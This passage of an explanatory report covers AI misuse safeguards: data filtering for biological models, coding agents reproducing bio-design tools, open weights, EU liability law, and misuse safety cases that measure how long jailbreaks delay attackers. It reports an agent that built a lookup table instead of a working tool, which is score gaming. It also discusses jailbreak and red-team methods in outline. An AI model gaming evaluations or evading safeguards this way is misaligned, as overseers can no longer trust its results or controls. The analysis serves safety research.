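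In its summary of the study, AISI calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The control it provides therefore depends on whether the attacker can train models. Someone who uses the downloaded model unchanged gets a weaker tool for some viruses, while an attacker with training skills has to spend about $80 more.

Keeping viral data away from attackers would help, but it might not be enough. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63 per cent of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33 per cent on another.

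The study measures skill at prediction, not the ability to make a dangerous virus, and nobody can reliably estimate one from the other. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences between model sizes are somewhat uncertain. Their prices also exclude the work of finding and preparing data, though most of the relevant sequences are public. Recovery might become much more expensive for much larger models, but a cheaper attack than the one they tested may exist.

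GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can now do some of this retraining for people who lack the skill. It recommends that developers of powerful dual-use biological models check users' identities instead of relying on filtering. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) similarly proposes tiers of access, partly because a developer that manages access can also oversee how people use the tool.

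### Rebuilding a tool without access to it

Restricting access is less useful if an outsider can build a similar tool from its published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI and the research organisation SecureBio, tested whether coding agents can do this. The researchers gave four AI models the training data for three biological tools and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing each one. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics chip and no internet access. The models made three attempts each at every task, for a total of 72 attempts across all four. The researchers then compared one function of each new tool with the same function of the original.

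| Tool | Availability | Average score (original = 100) | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed tool for designing molecules | Closed | 99 to 102, depending on the agent and on what it read | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Open | 77 to 110 with the full paper, depending on the agent | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | Open | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

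The best attempt at ProteinMPNN, by Claude Opus 5, scored 112.5, while ProteinMPNN's original training code scored only 89 with the same 12 hours and hardware. For RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100, but it had built a lookup table of known proteins instead of a working design tool. RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero within the time limit, so the agents' failure may reflect the time limit more than their ability.

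Keeping technical details out of a paper gave little protection. For ProteinMPNN, agents that read only the abstract averaged 84.5, compared with 92.2 for those that read the full paper. Some agents may have recalled the tool from training. A model reviewed the records of all 72 attempts and found clear signs of this in 7 and possible signs in 17 more, mostly in attempts at ProteinMPNN.

The closed tool is the most relevant to managed access, but the evidence on it is limited. It was the simplest of the three tools, and its score measured only whether its molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful. The agents also received training data that an attacker might have to find. Muthupandiyan and colleagues see a case for controls on data, but they did not test how the agents would perform without the data they were given.

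Claude Fable 5 refused the task. The open-weight model Kimi K3 accepted it and reached 97.7 on ProteinMPNN in its best attempt. Fable's safeguards worked, but someone who wanted such a tool could still have used Kimi.

### The dispute over open weights

Critics of open release say that it ends the developer's control. They are right about monitoring, bans and withdrawal, and the developer's other powers are weak. Mistakes also last longer, because a dangerous skill in published weights remains in every copy, whereas OpenAI can tighten a faulty classifier on a hosted model in an afternoon.

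Defenders of open release answer that published weights let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. This is an advantage when companies can refuse to give AISI their newest models. Open weights also let security teams, such as a hospital's, run a model on their own machines without sending confidential code to another company or having a classifier interrupt their work. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate cybersecurity work.

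Another argument for open release is that it adds little harm where attackers already have alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their "marginal risk", the risk they add to existing technology after accounting for existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not measured this.

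The argument from marginal risk depends on measuring control against the alternatives attackers already have. A small marginal risk doesn't show that total harm stays under an acceptable limit. Critics can't refute the argument by pointing out that nobody can recall the weights, because a model that can't be recalled may still add almost nothing to what attackers can do.

How much harm an open-weight release adds depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Those closed models ran on company computers, where the company could refuse requests and ban users, so their earlier release does not show that the open models gave attackers nothing new. For an attacker whom a company would detect and ban, the real alternative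 is the best open-weight model already published. Compared with that, the first open model to reach a new level of skill could add a lot of harm, while the tenth would add very little.

The same lag limits what restricted release can achieve. If it holds for the functions that OpenAI reserved for its testers, attackers could get something similar from an open-weight model within about half a year. Restricting access would then mainly give defenders time to find and patch flaws first. The lag is also shrinking; it was six to ten months through most of 2025.

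Marginal risk can grow after release because people may retrain a published model or combine it with better software. An assessment made on the day of release could therefore soon underestimate the risk.

### Manufacturer's control in European law

A developer's ability to change a product after release will soon have legal consequences under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive treats software as a product and defines "manufacturer's control" in Article 4. Manufacturers have control when they add components to a product or modify it, or when they authorise or consent to someone else doing so. They also have control if they can supply software updates or upgrades, themselves or through a third party.

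Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, or from a missing update needed to keep the product safe. The developer of a hosted model can update it at any time, so it will find the defence hard to use.

An open-weight developer's position is less clear. It can supply a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. The directive's preamble says that manufacturers should not be liable for a missing update if they supplied it and the owner failed to install it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer too.

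The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A model that a university publishes for research would probably qualify. Weights that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid services may not, and a licence that forbids certain uses may not count as open source. A business that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can still be liable for the model's defects.

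The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write them into national law. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

Even then, the directive will cover only some of the harm from misuse. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so a scam victim could not normally use it to recover lost savings. A patient injured after an AI-assisted attack on a hospital might have a claim, but would have to prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. A successful jailbreak may not be enough to prove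 the defect. If the patient proved both, the attacker's part in the harm would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.

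## Risk models and safety cases that combine the evidence

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to make one judgement about harm from measurements of different things, such as the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, the share of misuse a monitor catches and whether attackers return after a ban. It can do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could be dangerous and argues that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

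Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for an invented developer with a hosted AI assistant. Their central idea is to measure safeguards by how much they slow an attacker down, and then to estimate how much harm the delay prevents.

### Which attackers the case covers

The case concerns novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The case therefore excludes state espionage groups, professional extortionists, and scammers who only need a message translated.

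The developer begins with a broad danger, such as cyber attacks, and narrows it to a specific route to harm, such as writing a computer virus. Clymer and colleagues leave the choice of danger open, but they mention novices who try to develop pathogens in parts of their evidence. The method suits such projects, which are slow and need many separate pieces of help.

The hypothetical developer trains its assistant to refuse, screens prompts and answers with classifiers, checks users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price is low enough for a novice to afford. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

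### Measuring how much time safeguards cost

Experts on the chosen danger write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack. They don't show the requests to the staff who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to those requests. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer the requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

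Each red-teamer's curve shows how many of their requests had been fulfilled after a given time spent evading safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want the curves to overstate what a novice could do. The red-teamers are more skilled than novices, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer. They may also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

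Bans need a separate test because red-teamers who kept getting banned would spend much of their time opening accounts and little of it looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. Another team determines the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If a red-teamer needs 40 hours to fulfil 30 requests and triggers three bans, and each new account takes 20 hours, the curve shows 100 hours for those 30 requests.

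The account-opening team can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much time criminal methods would save. That estimate could matter a great deal, because someone with a stolen access key may not need to open an account.

Tests also differ from real use when the developer repairs jailbreaks daily. A red-teamer with a new jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the next repair. A novice might need only three answers a day, since the rest of the project takes time. The developer therefore runs its repairs in the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If red-teamers find too few jailbreaks to test the repairs properly, the developer can make several variants of one jailbreak and give each to a different person.

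Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attempts than the red team made.

### From lost time to yearly risk

The uplift model turns the lost time into expected harm per year. It compares three situations: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts on the danger |
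| D | Expected damage from each success | Experts on the danger |
| f(t) | Probability density of t, the time an attacker invests in an attempt | Experts on the danger |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Experts on the danger |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E(r) |
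| r | Number of harmful requests the attacker has fulfilled | Varies over an attempt |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| E(r) | Total time spent on evading safeguards to fulfil r requests, which varies between attackers | Red-team and ban tests |

Risk R is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

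R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. Uplift U is the difference:

U = R(post) − R(none)

(In the paper, the formula for R(none) contains p_pre, but the definitions require p_none. With p_pre there, any safeguard that worked would make uplift negative, as if releasing the assistant reduced harm.)

The red-team results enter through one further equation:

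p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) days, the time the attacker spends evading them. At three requests a day, for example, 90 requests take 30 days. If evading safeguards for those requests takes another 30 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 60 is what it would have been on day 30 without safeguards.

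In an invented example, attackers make 10 attempts a year, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. Half the attackers spend 60 days on an attempt and half spend 180. Safeguards use up 30 of those days, so their chances of success fall to those of attackers who spent 30 and 150 days with the unprotected assistant.

| Situation | Chance after 60 days | Chance after 180 days | Average chance | Yearly risk | Uplift |
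|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 5% | 3% | 300 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | 7% | 700 | 400 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 8% | 5% | 500 | 200 |

The safeguards halve the uplift, from 400 to 200. If the developer has set a ceiling of 250 on uplift, it can release the assistant. If a universal jailbreak then removes the whole delay, uplift returns to 400 and exceeds the ceiling.

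A developer can also use the model to work backwards from a ceiling to a target for the safeguards, a use AISI hopes such models will allow. If the chances rise evenly between the days given, each day of delay prevents about 6.7 units of harm a year, so the developer needs 22.5 days of delay to bring uplift down to 250.

Actual jailbreak times look short by this standard. AISI's expert needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the better protected of two systems. If finding a jailbreak took every attacker one working day, uplift would fall only from 400 to about 393. A novice would probably need much longer, but the safety case relies by design on people who are more skilled than novices.

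Repairs could lengthen the delay. If the developer closed the jailbreak every week and each replacement took another working day, a 60-day attempt would lose eight or nine days and a 180-day attempt about 26. Uplift would fall to about 286, still over the ceiling. In this example, the speed of repair matters more than how long the first jailbreak takes.

Measures outside the assistant fit into the same equations. If hospitals and police halved the damage from each success, D would fall to 500 and the uplift with safeguards would fall from 200 to 100. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their case but note that the model can include them.

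### A ceiling on total risk or on added risk

Clymer and colleagues word their main claim in two ways. One is that the assistant with its safeguards "does not pose risk above a certain level", which can be read as a ceiling on total risk, R(post). The other is that it does not increase risk above a threshold, which can be read as a ceiling on added risk, U. They probably mean added risk, since their model outputs U.

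The invented assistant passes if the ceiling of 250 applies to added risk, which is 200, but fails if it applies to total risk, which is 500. No developer could meet a ceiling of 250 on total risk, because the risk is already 300 without the assistant.

A ceiling on total risk expresses absolute control, while a ceiling on added risk expresses relative control. Added risk is measured against a world without the assistant, so it also depends on rival tools. If better rivals raised the average chance without this assistant to 5 per cent, its uplift would fall from 200 to zero, although the yearly risk would still be 500.

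Added risk is the fairer test of one developer's conduct, because the developer can't do much about the 300. A government deciding how much harm the public should face would also need the total.

### Testing and responding after release

Because safeguards that pass before release may fail later, the invented developer follows three policies:

- It tests the assistant's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the ceiling.
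- It keeps testing throughout deployment. Red-teamers may work for months, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them where criminals do.
- If the tests predict that risk will pass the ceiling, it strengthens the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

Clymer and colleagues call the month a grace period and chose its length arbitrarily. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. Attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day someone releases a universal jailbreak. From then on, each attacker's chance of success rises from its current level as fast as it would with the unprotected assistant. They averaged many runs to show how yearly risk changes over time.

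In their example, risk rises after the jailbreak but takes three months to exceed the ceiling, because attackers still have to do the rest of their work. A developer that restores its safeguards within one month therefore seems to have plenty of time.

However, the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the one month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the developer learns of it, a response that takes a month comes more than 14 weeks after the jailbreak appeared, when risk has already passed the ceiling. The paper is also inconsistent about what should start the month. In one outline of the safety case, the developer acts when risk is rising towards the ceiling, but in the full version it acts when risk is already above the ceiling, which could leave the assistant above it for a month.

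Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't erase what attackers have already learned. In the invented example, someone starts a 60-day attempt on the day the jailbreak appears, and the developer fixes the jailbreak 30 days later. By then, the attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success, which would normally take 60 days to reach with the safeguards working. The attempt still has 30 days left, so the risk could keep rising after the fix.

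The argument fails completely for harm that takes hours. Suppose 30 people a day use a jailbreak for an attack that takes six hours. By the end of a one-month grace period, about 900 attacks will have finished. Anthropic investigated GTG-1002 for ten days, well under a month, but Claude needed only a few hours to extract and sort a victim's data.

Harm that needs only a few requests has the same problem. If one answer is enough, the jailbreak has to work only once, and fixing it the next morning doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the answer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow when a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. They also expect difficulty when harm can be done in many ways, because no set of test requests will represent them all. They suggest testing an easy or nearly harmless task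 from the same category, on the assumption that users who can't get help with that task won't get help with the others.

### How the parts support the conclusion

The safety case arranges all this as a hierarchy of claims. The main claim, that risk stays below the ceiling, rests on three others: the assistant can raise risk substantially only by helping novices along the chosen route, the safeguards and policies keep that risk down, and the developer will keep both in place. The second of these depends on many smaller claims, for example that the test requests resemble real ones and that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use.

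Laying out the claims in a safety case lets critics see which ones to test. Shah and colleagues recommend that a red team identify the assumptions a safety case depends on and look for counterexamples. For example, if classifiers are supposed to detect questions about one step in making a biological weapon, testers look for questions about that step that the classifiers miss. The developer then decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work.

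The hierarchy can also make the evidence look firmer than it is. Several of the claims, including the claim that the uplift model's inputs are cautious, are supported only by "expert assessment". According to Shah and colleagues, developers still lack a good way to turn stress tests into a number that settles whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across different real uses.

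*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for departing from practice in older safety-critical industries. It argues that they usually justify a finished system at deployment and give too little attention to reducing hazards throughout the system's life. The paper mostly addresses work on misalignment, and its criticism applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues, in whose safety case the developer continues testing after release. But their case begins with a dangerous model that already exists. If the safety case started earlier, the developer could also consider whether to train that capability into a general assistant at all.

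### What happens when the assumptions fail

The uplift model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, but an assistant may encourage people who would never have tried on their own. If its release raises the number of attempts in the invented example from 10 to 15, yearly risk with safeguards becomes 750 and uplift becomes 450. The developer is then far over its ceiling, even though the safeguards still take up 30 days of every attacker's time. Safeguards could also put people off, and with 8 attempts, uplift would be only 100.

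The simulation similarly assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. This seems unlikely for a jailbreak that spreads on social media.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If they aren't, the chance of a very bad year can change even when average harm stays the same. With ten independent attempts and an average success chance of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 40 per cent, and ten successes are practically impossible. If one shared flaw decided all ten attempts, there would be a 5 per cent chance of ten successes and 10,000 units of harm. Expected harm is 500 units in both cases. A society that could recover from one success but not from ten would need to limit harm in the worst years as well as average harm.

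Time is the only barrier in the model, so the assistant can affect risk only by changing how far an attacker gets in a given time. But an assistant could also help an attacker choose a more damaging target. If it raised the damage from each success by a fifth, yearly risk with safeguards would be 600 and uplift would be 300. Some obstacles may also remain however long an attacker spends on them. A novice without access to a laboratory may be no closer to a weapon after a year, whatever the assistant explains.

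Attackers in the model also make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers may skip a request that the assistant refuses and look up the answer elsewhere. They would then lose less time than the red-team curve suggests.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. They also consider an uncertain model generally better than none, but advise caution when a conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. Too much caution can also be a problem, since evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden companies unnecessarily.

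The reply is convincing when the direction of an error is obvious, as with red-teamers who are more skilled than novices. The direction is harder to see with the baseline. A cautious expert might put the average chance of success without the assistant at 4 per cent instead of 3. This raises the baseline risk from 300 to 400 and lowers uplift from 200 to 100, so the assistant looks safer. A cautious estimate of uplift needs a low baseline, and experts who estimate each input separately may not notice this.

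Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the number of attempts, the damage per success and the added chance of success could each be half or twice the best estimate, an estimated uplift of 200 could be as low as 25 or as high as 1,600. A ceiling of 250 is well inside that range, although all three estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues propose could replace some of the guesses by helping to estimate the difference between p_pre and p_none. Experts would still have to judge what success at a safe substitute task implies about real attacks.

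### Nine models of cyber attacks

Estimates from a different project show how much these inputs can vary. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. Each multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

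An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given success at the step before. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance, about 3 per cent of attacks succeed. If AI raises each chance to 60 per cent, about 8 per cent succeed. Modest help at every step can therefore more than double the number of successful attacks. A safeguard that halves the chance of completing any one step also halves the number of successful attacks.

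Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, from case studies and data on past attacks. They then asked how each would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve certain hacking tasks. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this procedure, which is similar to one the nuclear industry uses. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, to reduce overconfidence. For the other risk models, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts.

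AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models, most in amateur phishing. It lowered the expected loss in top-level espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which by itself lowered some averages, so the apparent reductions in loss may be partly an artefact.

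None of the four factors was the main cause of the increases overall. This is evidence against a model in which only the chance of success can change. If AI raised all four factors by 30 per cent, expected loss would nearly triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.86), but such a model would show a rise of only 30 per cent. However, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more frequent attacks increase the attacker's risk of arrest and require more infrastructure.

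For the small-firm ransomware model, the human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by only 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. When the factors were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The humans were not always consistent. One estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline with AI, perhaps having overlooked the baseline.

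Experts could agree and still be wrong, because there is no record of actual outcomes to check their estimates against. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues also left out improvements in defence because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present the numbers as a way for experts to find where they disagree.

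Because attackers in these risk models have unrestricted access, the results correspond to an assistant without safeguards. A developer would still have to add something like Clymer and colleagues' evasion curves to estimate the effect of its own safeguards. It would also need newer estimates, because AI models have improved greatly since October 2025.

### Who sets the ceiling

A risk calculation can't show how much risk is acceptable, so someone has to choose the limit. Clymer and colleagues leave this to the developer, which would set the limit by converting the risk levels in its safety framework into numbers. The company that wants to release the model would then also choose the standard for releasing it.

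Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave the threshold for severe harm unspecified and say that society should decide it based on its tolerance for risk. They regard human extinction as clearly severe and a fatal car crash as clearly not, because such crashes happen regularly. Most of the harms for which a developer might need a ceiling fall between the two.

Companies have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as requiring a company to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. This rule sets no limit on how much risk may remain afterwards. Because nobody has measured the risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

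The wording of capability thresholds also leaves room for judgement. Shah and colleagues discuss a threshold at which a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. To test whether a model has reached this threshold, a company has to decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful.

In their 2025 versions, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all relied on capability thresholds, and none set a maximum expected harm per year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came closest. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition gives the size of the event OpenAI wanted to prevent but not the highest probability it would accept, so it doesn't limit expected harm.

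The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to state how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must normally define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, and justify their choice. Outsiders can therefore criticise the standard each company chooses, but the code sets no common figure.

The American standards institute NIST has drafted AI 800-1, voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk. The draft explains why this risk is hard to map and measure, and doesn't set a numerical ceiling on it. Chan and Anderljung, in *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800 1*, call the draft a commendable first step but ask NIST to specify which models it covers. A ceiling would also need to specify the models it covers, because a limit that is reasonable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may be far too generous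 for a specialised biology tool with a few thousand.

A developer without a numerical risk threshold can still compare its model with one that people already accept. Clymer and colleagues suggest aiming for a risk similar to that of a weaker model without safeguards. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it argued that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to express risk in deaths or dollars, but it assumes that the older model's risk was acceptable. If a company compares each release with the previous one and allows a small increase every time, risk can grow considerably even though every release passes the test. An increase of 10 per cent at each of eight releases would more than double the risk.
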